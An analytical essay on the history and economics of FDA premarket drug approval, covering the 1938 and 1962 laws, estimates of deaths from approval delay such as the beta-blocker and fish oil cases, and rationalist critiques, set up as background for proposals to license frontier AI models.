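# Opposing the FDA's drug approval system while proposing an FDA-style licence for AI

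## What does it mean to need approval before sale?

Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Economists have argued for decades that this rule kills more people by keeping good drugs from the sick than it saves by stopping bad ones, and the writers known as rationalists have taken up the argument. Yet some of these writers, and many others who share their fears about artificial intelligence (AI), want the government to test and approve advanced AI models before release. They often cite the FDA as an example to follow.

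The rationalists are a loose community of writers and readers around the forum LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex (later Astral Codex Ten). Many of them believe AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. They worry mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

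Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, wants AI developers to prove their systems safe before release, as drug companies must. Her institute is the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in frontier AI. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, she cites another 2023 statement, in which leading AI researchers and executives put extinction from AI in the same class of risk as pandemics and nuclear war. She also agrees with much of the economists' complaint, writing that drug regulators have little incentive to take risks and that their shrinking tolerance for risk has raised the cost of new drugs and slowed innovation.

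The disputed rule is premarket approval, which bars a firm from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI policy, attributes the rule's strength to this control over market entry. A company must produce the evidence before it can sell, so the company, not the public, bears the burden of proof. American drug law took more than half a century to reach that arrangement.

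### Three laws and two scandals

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required that a drug's label not be false or misleading and that it state the amount of any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine, according to the FDA's *Part I*, a chapter of the agency's own history. A maker did not have to show anything to anyone before selling. To get a product off the market, the government had to prove that the label was false. In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed that power, ruling in a case about a worthless cancer treatment that the act did not cover false claims of a cure. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only when the seller intended to defraud. In *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, Meadows (2006) gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman sold as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed the court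 the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

A bill to replace the 1906 act reached the Senate in 1933 but stalled until a mass poisoning in 1937, which Ballentine (1981) describes in detail in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, and its chemist found that the powder would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. The FDA puts the dead at 107, many of them children; *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995), a medical journal article, counts 105. Selling an untested poison was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir" instead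 of a "solution". The word "elixir" implied alcohol, and the product contained none.

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, passed in June 1938, required a maker to file an application with full reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label (U.S. Congress, 1938). The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government refused it or postponed the date to as late as 180 days after filing. *Part II* of the FDA's agency history calls this premarket approval, but it was closer to compulsory notice with a veto, because the government had to act to stop an application from taking effect.

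That sixty-day limit was in force when the William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in dozens of countries. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, reviewed the application. The statute allowed her to refuse a drug if the tests were inadequate or there was too little information to judge its safety, although Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says she could refuse it only by proving it unsafe. An FDA historian quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) says Kelsey kept asking for proof of safety, which restarted the sixty days several times. In 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children.

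The FDA never approved thalidomide, but the drug still reached Americans. Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago* that makers at the time routinely posted new medicines to doctors and asked the doctors to try them out. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that Merrell had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge, and that the agency later identified 17 American cases of birth defects.

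Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, first about prices and then about the thin evidence behind many medicines. His bill was going nowhere until the thalidomide story broke. The U.S. Congress, in its *Drug Amendments of 1962*, then made three changes that still define the system:

- A maker must show "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. This is the efficacy requirement.
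- No drug goes on sale without a positive decision. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, and silence no longer means yes.
- The government may demand animal tests before anyone tries a drug on people, and investigators must, with some exceptions, obtain their subjects' consent.

The 1962 law was only loosely related to the thalidomide scandal. Thalidomide was dangerous, and the 1938 law had been enough to keep it out of pharmacies. The third change addressed how the drug had still reached American patients. The efficacy requirement, which economists would attack hardest, came out of Kefauver's hearings.

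The 1962 requirement that drugs be proven effective addressed a real problem. After 1962 the FDA had outside panels review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on safety alone, and it eventually judged about a third of them ineffective. Even before 1962, the agency had sometimes demanded proof of effectiveness for drugs meant to treat deadly conditions that already had a working treatment, reasoning that a worthless drug is unsafe if a patient takes it in place of a good one.

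### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

The maker of a new heart failure pill, for example, first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. This stage takes an average of 31 months, according to a 2016 estimate cited by HHS, the US health department. The company then asks the FDA for permission to test the pill on people, and sends the animal results and a plan for the trials. A review board of scientists and laypeople at the hospital or research institution also has to look at the plan.

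Trials normally run in three phases. In phase I, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the pill so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and spot obvious harms. In phase II, patients with the disease, usually up to a few hundred, take it for a first look at whether it helps. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, and they normally supply the "substantial evidence" the law requires. The company and the FDA agree beforehand on the end point, the measured outcome that will count as success. For heart failure, that might be survival. Sometimes the agency accepts a stand-in that shows up sooner, such as tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial.

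Most drug candidates fail in clinical trials. IntuitionLabs, a commercial vendor, gives pass rates of 47% for phase I, 28% for phase II and 55% for phase III. At those rates, about seven in every hundred drugs that enter human trials get as far as an application for approval.

If the pill is one of the seven, the company submits its data and FDA teams review it. The agency aims to decide within ten months on a standard application and six on a priority one. It can approve the pill, refuse it, or ask for more studies. Once the pill is on sale, the company must report the side effects it learns of, and doctors and patients can report them through a voluntary scheme called MedWatch. The FDA can respond by adding a warning to the label, limiting the drug's use or, rarely, withdrawing it. The AI Now Institute considers the agency much weaker at this stage than before sale, because a company that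 is already selling needs the regulator's goodwill less.

For drugs approved between 2014 and 2018, human trials took an average of 89.8 months, or about seven and a half years, from permission to start them to the application for approval, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies*. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median of 11.7 months for the FDA's review of the new drugs of 2024. These figures cover different sets of drugs and mix means with medians, so they support only a rough total. Including animal work, the whole process takes around eleven years, of which the FDA's review takes less than one.

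FDA review used to be far slower. *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time* finds a median review time of 26.6 months from 1980 to 1992 and 10.0 months since 2012. In 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency committed to deadlines. The FDA now reviews cancer drugs faster than its European counterpart does. *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025), from the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, compares 152 drugs that both agencies approved and finds a median review time of 207 days in the United States and 422 in Europe.

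People who argue about the FDA often fail to distinguish the time spent on trials from the time spent on review. Critics who blame the agency for a ten-year delay are counting the trials, while defenders who answer that it decides in under a year are leaving them out, even though the law is the reason many trials take the form they do. Neither number measures the delay the FDA causes, which is the review time plus whatever time the law adds to the testing that companies would do anyway to convince doctors and insurers or to protect themselves in court. Nobody can observe that added time directly.

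A study that AJMC (2026) reported found that the median time from first human trial to insurance coverage was 9.3 years in the United States, 8.9 in Germany and 11.1 in France. These similar totals are little help in estimating how long testing would last without a rule requiring approval before sale, because all three countries have such a rule.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who has to say yes or no can make two kinds of mistake, which statisticians call type I and type II errors. For drugs, these are wrongful approval and wrongful delay.

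| | The drug is good | The drug is harmful or useless |
|---|---|---|
| **The FDA allows it** | Correct decision | **Wrongful approval** (type I): patients take a bad drug, and investigators can often find out who was hurt |
| **The FDA withholds it** | **Wrongful delay** (type II): patients go without a good drug, and nobody can say which of them it would have saved | Correct decision |

The elixir of 1937 shows why the victims of a bad drug can be identified. FDA inspectors traced the bottles from the factory through salesmen and druggists to individual patients. Ballentine relates that one inspector in South Carolina followed a rumour about a dead mill worker to a fresh grave, where the family had left his medicines, as was the custom. Among them was a bottle of the elixir with the doctor's label still legible.

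A death can't be traced in the same way to a drug that the patient never took. If a man dies of heart failure a year before the pill goes on sale, his death certificate records heart failure, and his family may never have heard of the pill. Later trials can't identify him either, because they measure rates. If a trial shows that the pill cuts deaths from ten in a hundred to eight, then two of every hundred untreated patients died because they didn't have it, but no doctor can say which two. Critics of the FDA call these people the invisible graveyard, and their number has to be estimated.

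*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, argues that this difference distorts officials' judgment. When a bad drug harms a child, reporters can interview the parents and Congress can summon the official who approved it. Neither happens when a drug is delayed. The page quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller says his supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but would not sign, because a quick approval would look terrible if anything went wrong.

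This is one man's recollection, and it dates from before the 1992 law. The critics themselves say the reforms of the 1990s reduced wrongful delay without raising the rate of drug withdrawals. They also acknowledge AIDS patients as an exception, because these patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, organised, and put real pressure on the agency.

A second argument on the same page is that wrongful approvals tend to correct themselves, while wrongful delays do not. The reasoning is that a bad drug leads to suffering, complaints and lawsuits, and so loses its market. This is plausible for a poison that kills within weeks, but much less so for a drug that does nothing, or for one that slightly raises the rate of heart attacks, whose victims are as anonymous as those of delay. The ineffective drugs of 1938 to 1962 are a problem for the argument, since many had been on sale for years and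 it took a government review to remove them.

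## How do economists count the harm done by slow drug approval?

Sam Peltzman, then an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the money that the 1962 efficacy requirement saved patients on bad drugs with the value of the good drugs it kept from them (*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, 1973). The requirement would save patients very little if people stopped buying useless drugs without government help, so he used sales figures to test whether they did. Most later estimates of the cost of FDA regulation start from his article.

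### Peltzman's study of the 1962 law

He began by counting. From 1951 to 1962 companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States, meaning drugs made of a single chemical that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1. The law might not have caused the drop, so Peltzman needed a forecast of what companies would have done without it. He assumed that they want a stock of drugs to match the size of the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have:

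new drugs this year = a + b × (prescriptions sold) + c × (spending on doctors) − k × (drugs already introduced)

Peltzman's equation uses sales and spending from about two years earlier, which is how long development took at the time. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962, where it accounts for 80% of the variation. For the years after 1962, it predicts 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced.

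The equation is based on only fifteen annual observations and has no term for the state of chemistry. If researchers had used up the easy discoveries by 1962, the resulting fall in new drugs would appear as an effect of the law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is better evidence, because British chemists faced the same science. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

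Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were worthless, so Peltzman next had to estimate their value. Economists measure what buyers gain from a product by consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. Exaggerated claims make a drug's surplus look larger than it is at first, but demand falls as doctors and patients learn how well the drug works. Peltzman reasoned that if the FDA was now screening out such drugs, demand for those introduced after 1962 should hold up noticeably better than demand for earlier ones had.

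The new chemicals launched in 1960–62 held an average of 8.3% of prescriptions in their drug class after one year and the same share after four years, at a slightly lower relative price. The share for those launched in 1964–66 fell from 4.9% to 3.8% over the same period. Peltzman estimated from these small changes that first-year waste on ineffective drugs before the law was $0.4 million.

Peltzman's estimate of the loss was far larger. From a demand curve for new drugs, he calculated that one year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million after it. The $42 million difference recurs for as long as the drugs stay in use. If it recurs for ever, its present value is $420 million at a discount rate of 10% a year. After adjusting for waste and for changes in demand over time, Peltzman estimated a net loss of $330 million to about $400 million on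 each year's new drugs, depending on whether the benefits last fifteen years or for ever. Americans were spending $5.2 billion a year on prescriptions, so the law cost them about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

Peltzman told readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude. The result depends heavily on how sensitive buyers are to price. His two estimates of that sensitivity differed by a factor of ten, and he used the midpoint. Elsewhere he usually chose the assumption less favourable to his conclusion.

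He also checked the market evidence against expert evaluations published by the American Medical Association. From these he classed 16 of 80 new chemicals from 1960–62 as doubtful or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share halved, although in samples this small that could be chance. He estimated that the waste fell from $17.3 million a year before the law to $3.4 million after, but pointed out that the value of new drugs had shrunk by a similar proportion. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data.

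This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's later review, which judged about a third of the drugs cleared between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. The two differ partly because Peltzman left combination products, which were new mixtures of old ingredients, out of his main estimate. These products outnumbered new chemicals by more than five to one before 1962, and the medical association was especially critical of them.

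The other part is more damaging, because steady sales are evidence of a drug's worth only if its users can tell whether it works. Marc T. Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, classes medicines as credence goods because even a sophisticated buyer may be unable to judge their therapeutic merits after using them. Most people with a cold get better whatever they take, so an ineffective tonic can sell steadily for decades and count as a success under Peltzman's test.

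Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, also changed the meaning of his figure by presenting a loss of $300–400 million a year as a cost in sickness and death. Peltzman's own article measures what patients would have been willing to pay for prescriptions, and it leaves the law's effects on drug safety to a longer study. Readers cannot calculate a number of deaths from that measure, and for a drug that saves lives, the retail demand curve is a poor guide to what patients lost.

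### Generic drugs and a six-month vaccine delay

Peltzman's hardest problem was judging drugs that never appeared. Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, avoided this problem in *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) by studying generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have run out, and the COVID-19 vaccines.

Doctors already know whether a brand-name drug works, so delaying its generic copy protects hardly anyone from an ineffective drug. The law called for a decision on generic applications within 180 days, but by 2015 the median application took 42 months. The delay costs money because prices fall little until a second generic arrives. According to an FDA analysis that Mulligan cites, generics sold for 6% less than the brand when there was only one, 48% less with two and 56% less with three. After new legislation and a new commissioner in 2017, monthly approvals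 rose from 54 to 73.

Mulligan put these facts into a model in which each manufacturer decides how much to sell given what its rivals sell. He added up the gains to buyers and sellers, then subtracted what companies spend on approval and the value of future drugs lost because inventors earn less. In the model, the first generic leaves society worse off by about 2% of the profit the patent holder used to make, while the second and third each add 3 to 4%. Across all markets, the net gain from the extra competition between 2012 and 2020 is a little over 1% of that profit. Mulligan considers this the same order of magnitude as Peltzman's 8% of drug spending, though probably smaller. The gap between the two figures is large, but Mulligan was measuring a partial loosening of the rules and Peltzman the whole effect of a law.

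He estimated the cost of a six-month vaccine delay in two ways. The simpler one multiplies half a year by 500,000 COVID deaths a year, by the 90% of those deaths that a vaccine would prevent, and by $2.1 million per life, which gives $0.47 trillion. The $2.1 million is well below the roughly $10 million that American economists normally use, because most of the dead were old or already ill.

The second method adds what people give up to avoid infection while they wait, such as work, schooling and medical appointments. Mulligan assumed that a vaccine would raise private production by 3 to 10% and cut deaths by one to two thirds, which gives an estimate of $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion. He also points out that people who can't get an approved product take other measures, some of which, like closing schools, never have to pass a test of safety or effectiveness. Peltzman's framework leaves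 this out.

These sums are large because a pandemic is expensive. They don't show how many months of delay the FDA was responsible for. The six months are an assumption, and readers can rescale the sums for a different figure. Moderna took only just over eleven months to get from settling its vaccine's genetic sequence, on 13 January 2020, to emergency authorisation, on 18 December. It spent most of that time testing and manufacturing, and some of the testing would have happened under any rule.

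Trust also affects how many lives a vaccine saves, because people have to agree to take it and many of them want to hear that someone independent has checked it. Mulligan accepts that a hasty approval could damage the FDA's reputation and make its later judgments less informative. He leaves measuring that harm to future research, so his totals don't include it.

### The beta-blocker deaths

Economists call the delay between a drug's arrival in one country and its later arrival in another the drug lag, and it was long in the 1970s and 1980s. *Deadly Overcaution*, an article published in about 1990 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that 114 of the 204 drugs introduced in the United States from 1977 to 1987 had been available in Britain first, by more than five years on average. Only 41 of the 186 drugs introduced in Britain had been available in the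 United States first. The researchers who made these counts found only a small difference between the two countries in how many drugs came off the market for safety reasons, which weakens the possible defence that the FDA's delays protected Americans from bad drugs.

The best-known casualties of the lag are heart attack patients who might have taken beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. The Patriot Post (2011), a conservative publication, gives the usual account. Doctors in Europe were widely prescribing beta-blockers by the mid-1970s to prevent second heart attacks, but the FDA held up approvals because the drugs caused cancer in animals. In 1981 it approved one for this purpose and announced that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year, so as many as 100,000 people may have died waiting. That estimate comes from multiplying 17,000 by six years, which gives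 102,000.

The 17,000 figure is hard to trace. The Patriot Post credits it to the FDA without citing a document, and The New American repeats the passage almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither explains how the agency got the number. *How many people has the FDA killed today?*, a 2014 post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, gives a different total of 119,000 deaths over eight years and attributes it to the drug researcher Louis Lasagna. That is exactly seven times 17,000, which suggests that the total is based on the same annual figure.

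Some estimates at the time were lower. In Time's *Hope after heart attacks*, an official of the federal heart institute estimated that regular use of propranolol, the oldest of the common beta-blockers, could save at least 6,500 American lives a year. According to the same article, about 350,000 Americans a year survived a heart attack, and about 10% of them, or 35,000, died within a year. A drug would have to prevent nearly half of those deaths to save 17,000 people in that first year. The 17,000 figure is easier to believe if it includes deaths prevented in later years.

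William Wardell, a leading scholar of the drug lag, estimated that another beta-blocker, practolol, would save 10,000 lives a year. The table multiplies each estimate by six years, first assuming that every suitable patient took the drug from the first day, then assuming that half did.

| Estimated lives saved a year | All patients treated | Half treated |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 (credited to the FDA) | 102,000 | 51,000 |
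| 10,000 (Wardell, for practolol) | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 6,500 (heart institute official, for propranolol) | 39,000 | 19,500 |

The figure of half is only an illustration, but it is certainly wrong to assume that every eligible patient would have received the drug from the first day. *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (University of California, San Francisco, 2000) reports a study by the university's researchers, who found that doctors were still failing to prescribe the drugs to many heart attack patients nearly twenty years after the approval.

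The total also wrongly assumes that Americans had no beta-blockers before 1981. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, about three years after it went on sale in Europe, though not for heart attack survivors. Metoprolol had been on the American market since 1978, according to Citeline's *CIBA-GEIGY's Second Beta-Blocker Is Trasicor (Oxprenolol)*. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, so some heart attack survivors could have had the treatment, but the companies lacked permission to advertise it for that use. Dates vary widely between accounts because they refer to different drugs and different uses. Econlib, an economics reference site, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute both say beta-blockers arrived in Europe in 1967 and in the United States in 1976.

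Counting the deaths caused by delay also depends on when a drug's benefit was established. Some clinical evidence that beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack existed by 1974, but the large American trial of propranolol did not end until 1981. The FDA was not the only reason patients died before the benefit was established.

Finally, the total leaves out any harm that the delay prevented. Donald Kennedy, who ran the agency in the late 1970s, defended the animal studies by arguing that some beta-blockers had turned out to be potential causes of tumours and that patients would be taking them for years. Wardell thought this trivial compared with 10,000 lives. But the drug in his estimate, practolol, had by then damaged the eyes of some British patients badly enough for its maker to withdraw it from general use. An American regulator was therefore right to wait on practolol, though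 this doesn't justify delaying the whole class, since the other beta-blockers did not have this effect.

After these deductions, the delay probably still killed thousands of people. Even 10,000 deaths would be nearly a hundred times the toll of the 1937 elixir.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes a weaker case with misoprostol, a drug approved in 1988 to prevent stomach ulcers caused by painkillers. These ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year, and the drug reportedly made them fifteen times rarer. The FDA took nine and a half months to review it, which gives roughly 7,000 to 15,000 deaths attributed to the delay. This estimate assumes that any time spent on review is wrongful delay.

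### Why officials might prefer delay, and what changed in 1992

The economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok expect cases like the beta-blockers to recur, because a drug reviewer gets the blame for a wrongful approval and almost never for a wrongful delay. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* they argue that a regulator can make too few wrongful approvals. If faster decisions let through drugs that kill hundreds of people but save thousands who would have died waiting, patients as a whole are better off, though a journalist who counts only the deaths the drugs cause will report a scandal. They add that outside checks on the agency are weak. Drug companies know most about its mistakes but depend on its goodwill, and judges rarely overrule an official who tells them that a product is dangerous.

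The economists have good support from Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner whom the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes. Schmidt said he could not find one case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated it for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals had been too frequent to count.

Officials also have reason to be cautious because approval exposes so many people to a new drug. Wardell, a critic of the drug lag, observed that a drug passes almost overnight from a few hundred or a few thousand closely watched trial patients to several million ordinary ones. A mistake at that point could harm many people, so a sensible official with nothing to fear from Congress would still hesitate. The incentive argument therefore indicates the direction of the FDA's error but not its size. To show that the FDA is too cautious, someone has to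 specify how cautious it should be.

The fees and deadlines introduced in 1992 also changed the FDA's incentives. Review times have since more than halved, so the Competitive Enterprise Institute's complaints about waits of 30 months or more apply to the old system. Mulligan cites a 2008 study by the economist Tomas Philipson and others, who found that the 1992 reform brought large gains to patients with minimal loss of safety. The FDA's defenders can claim this as proof that the agency was able to fix itself, while its critics see proof that the earlier delays had done very little to protect patients.

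Review time may also affect which drugs exist. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) compared disease categories using drugs approved between 1999 and 2005. Reviews averaged 466 days and ranged from 46 to 1,827. In categories where the FDA took twice as long, companies had about six fewer drugs in development, or one fewer for each additional two and a half months. This is a correlation, and it could arise because diseases whose drugs are hard to evaluate are often diseases whose drugs are hard to invent. If the link is causal, the deaths from delay include people who died for lack of drugs that no company ever started developing, and they are even harder to count than the beta-blocker patients.

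Some critics dispute that the FDA has become less strict. In *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century*, written for the free-market Mercatus Center, Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016) argue that the agency had grown more restrictive over the previous two decades by demanding larger and longer trials. They object mainly to trials that test whether patients live longer. They think the FDA should check whether a cholesterol drug safely lowers cholesterol and leave the rest to doctors. In 2015, two senior FDA officials, Janet Woodcock and Karen Midthun, defended the agency's approach by pointing out that new treatments save lives only if they work.

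### The right error rate depends on the disease

Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo tried to work out how cautious the FDA ought to be. Their 2015 paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, applies Bayesian decision analysis, a method that weights each possible mistake by its probability and by the harm it does, and then looks for the rule with the smallest expected harm. In its simplest form the quantity to minimise is:

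expected loss = P(useless) × P(passes trial, if useless) × harm of approving it + P(works) × P(fails trial, if it works) × harm of withholding it

To approve fewer useless drugs and also reject fewer good ones, a regulator needs a larger trial, which takes longer. In a trial of a given size, a stricter pass mark stops more useless drugs but also more good ones. By convention, a useless drug may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial.

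An invented example shows why the severity of a disease matters. Suppose half of all drugs work, and the trial is large enough to detect 80% of those at the usual threshold, which lets 2.5% of useless drugs pass. For a deadly disease with no treatment, suppose withholding a good drug does ten units of harm and approving a useless one does one unit. For a mild disease, suppose withholding a good drug does one unit of harm and approving a useless one does ten.

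| Useless drugs that pass | Good drugs that fail | Expected loss, deadly disease | Expected loss, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 1.61 | 0.21 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 2% | 0.23 | 1.26 |

Dying patients do best under the loosest of the three rules because they have little to lose if a drug fails. Patients with the mild disease do slightly better under the strictest rule than under the other two.

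Montazerhodjat and Lo replaced the invented harms with estimates based on data about the burden of each disease. They found that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best rule would approve roughly a quarter of useless drugs, about ten times the customary rate. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best rate was a little over 1%, so the usual standard is too lenient for that disease. Gulfo and colleagues cite the paper to support their claim that fear has made the FDA too cautious, although the prostate cancer result points the other way. Mulligan cites a later version, by Leah Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), for the more careful point that the balance varies by disease.

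One weakness of the method is that it assumes the approval standard doesn't affect which drugs companies submit. If the FDA announced that a quarter of useless pancreatic cancer drugs would pass, companies would have reason to submit more of them, and the chance that any given submitted drug works would fall. The best standard would then be stricter than the calculated one. The FDA is also more flexible than the 2.5% figure suggests, since it already accepts earlier and weaker signs of benefit for some cancers.

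### Would anyone run the trials without the rule?

Every calculation so far depends on knowing whether the drug works. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, argues that the approval rule is a large part of the reason anyone knows this. A good trial is expensive, its results help rival companies, insurers and doctors who paid nothing for them, and a bad result can destroy the company's product. A company that can sell without a trial therefore has every reason to spend the money on advertising instead. On this view, the FDA makes companies produce evidence that would otherwise not exist, and its critics use that evidence to calculate how many lives a drug would have saved.

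Peltzman had considered a version of this idea in a footnote. If buyers lacked reliable information before 1962 and the law supplied it, demand for new drugs should have risen, perhaps enough for companies to develop more of them despite the cost. Instead, demand fell, and the number of new drugs fell by more than half. This is a fair objection to the claim that buyers gained more from the evidence than they lost, but it doesn't answer the claim that the evidence would otherwise be missing. The history supports Kapczynski on that point, since it took a government review to identify the ineffective drugs from 1938 to 1962.

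Settling the dispute requires knowing how much testing would continue without the rule, and none of these estimates measures that. The Competitive Enterprise Institute itself grants that much of it would continue. Peltzman compared the system after 1962 with the one before it, in which the FDA already checked every new drug for safety. Mulligan put a dollar value on months of delay, and the beta-blocker estimate covers one use of one class of drugs. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page from the critics' own website, concedes that the lives lost to the post-1962 controls are difficult to estimate. The evidence is good enough to support quicker decisions, faster approval of generics and looser standards for dying patients, but not to estimate what Americans would gain or lose if companies could sell drugs without FDA approval.

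## What did rationalist writers say against the FDA?

Rationalist writers began from the economists' argument that nobody counts the patients who die waiting for a drug. In September 2008 the economist Robin Hanson brought up how slowly the FDA approved drugs that other countries already allowed. Someone answered by citing thalidomide, which had deformed about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, replied the same day in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). He asked how many Americans had died waiting for all the foreign drugs that turned out well. He cited an estimate that the FDA's longer process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. He thought people had long given "the many silent deaths of regulation" less weight than a few visible deaths from the lack of it. One reader objected that the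 estimate leaves out the fake cures nobody tries to sell because the FDA would refuse them.

Most of the essay is about how the attitude behind that remark misled Yudkowsky when he was young, although the remark sounds like a case against regulating any technology when quoted alone. He had sorted people into friends and enemies of progress, and until about 1997 he failed to see that a technology might wipe out humanity. Molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of machines atom by atom, changed his mind because he expected it to favour attackers over defenders. The essay mentions AI only as something he then wanted to develop at full speed, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, and he calls this a mistake. The essay treats extinction as a different kind of risk from a bad drug, but it doesn't propose a licence for nanotechnology or AI.

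### The infant fish oil case

Some babies are born unable to digest food, often because part of the bowel is missing or damaged, and doctors keep them alive by feeding them through a vein. The standard American fluid, Intralipid, was based on soybean oil. Many patients on intravenous feeding developed liver disease, and some needed a transplant or died. Europe also had a fluid based on fish oil, called Omegaven, but in the early 2000s nobody thought the difference mattered.

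Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* tells what happened next, based mostly on a speech by Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital. In 2002 she needed a fluid for a patient with a soy allergy, and the FDA let her import Omegaven within 48 hours. She gave the leftovers to a colleague who was studying liver disease in mice, and the mice stayed healthy. The team then wrote almost twenty grant proposals and were repeatedly told that everyone knew the fats weren't to blame. In 2004 a surgeon asked them to try the fluid on Charlie, a newborn with failing liver function and no other options, and he recovered.

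The FDA allowed more imports, one patient at a time, and later let the hospital use Omegaven as part of a study. In 2006 the FDA paid for a small randomised trial, in which the death rate on Omegaven was a quarter of the rate on the older fluid. Other doctors found the trial too small to be convincing, but the hospital was convinced and refused to run a larger one because some babies would have had to get the older fluid. Fresenius, which owned Omegaven, did not apply for American approval until 2012, and the FDA approved it in July 2018.

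gutsandgrowth's *Parenteral Nutrition the Scar Remains* (2021), a post on a medical blog, summarises the best numbers, which came from a later study by Gura and colleagues. The liver disease resolved in 65% of 189 children on fish oil and 16% of 73 on soybean oil. The soybean group came from earlier records, from 1999 to 2012, while the fish oil group ran from 2004 to 2018, so some of the gap could reflect better care in later years. Care would have to have improved a great deal to explain all of it. A sceptical Econlib reader who had seen many promising drugs fail said he would bet against Omegaven in a large randomised trial.

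Yudkowsky made the missing approval a central case of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story*. In economics, an equilibrium is a situation where nobody gains by changing course alone, and Gura's history fits it well. The company stood to earn little from a cheap fluid for a rare condition, so it didn't want to pay for an application. The FDA couldn't approve a drug that no company had submitted. Funders wanted stronger evidence before paying for a trial, and the doctors who had the evidence thought a trial unethical. Each had a defensible reason.

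### Drum's challenge and Alexander's reply

Alexander told the story in August 2021 as an example of how the FDA always behaves, and he got much of it wrong. In his first version, the approved fluid lacked fish oil that babies need for development, so they died or suffered permanent brain damage. Marginal Revolution's *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict* (2021) and Econlib both repeated this version. Alexander soon changed the brain damage to liver damage, but he still blamed the FDA for twenty years of preventable harm.

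The political blogger Kevin Drum read the same speech by Gura and placed the blame elsewhere. In Jabberwocking's *A 3-part story about short bowel syndrome and the FDA*, he points out that she complained about funders, journals, other doctors and the manufacturer, but hardly about the FDA. The agency had suggested that she apply for regular permission to study the drug. When Fresenius finally applied, it asked for approval only to treat liver disease, and the FDA helped widen the application to cover using the fluid to prevent the disease as well. The agency also accepted comparisons with past patients in place of another randomised trial. Drum counted a six-year delay from the application to the approval.

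The length of the delay depends on where the count starts:

| Starting point | Years until approval in 2018 |
|---|---|
| First American patient on Omegaven, 2002 | 16 |
| First infant treated for liver disease, 2004 | 14 |
| Fresenius's application, 2012 | 6 |
| NBC's report on the unapproved drug, 2013 | 5 |
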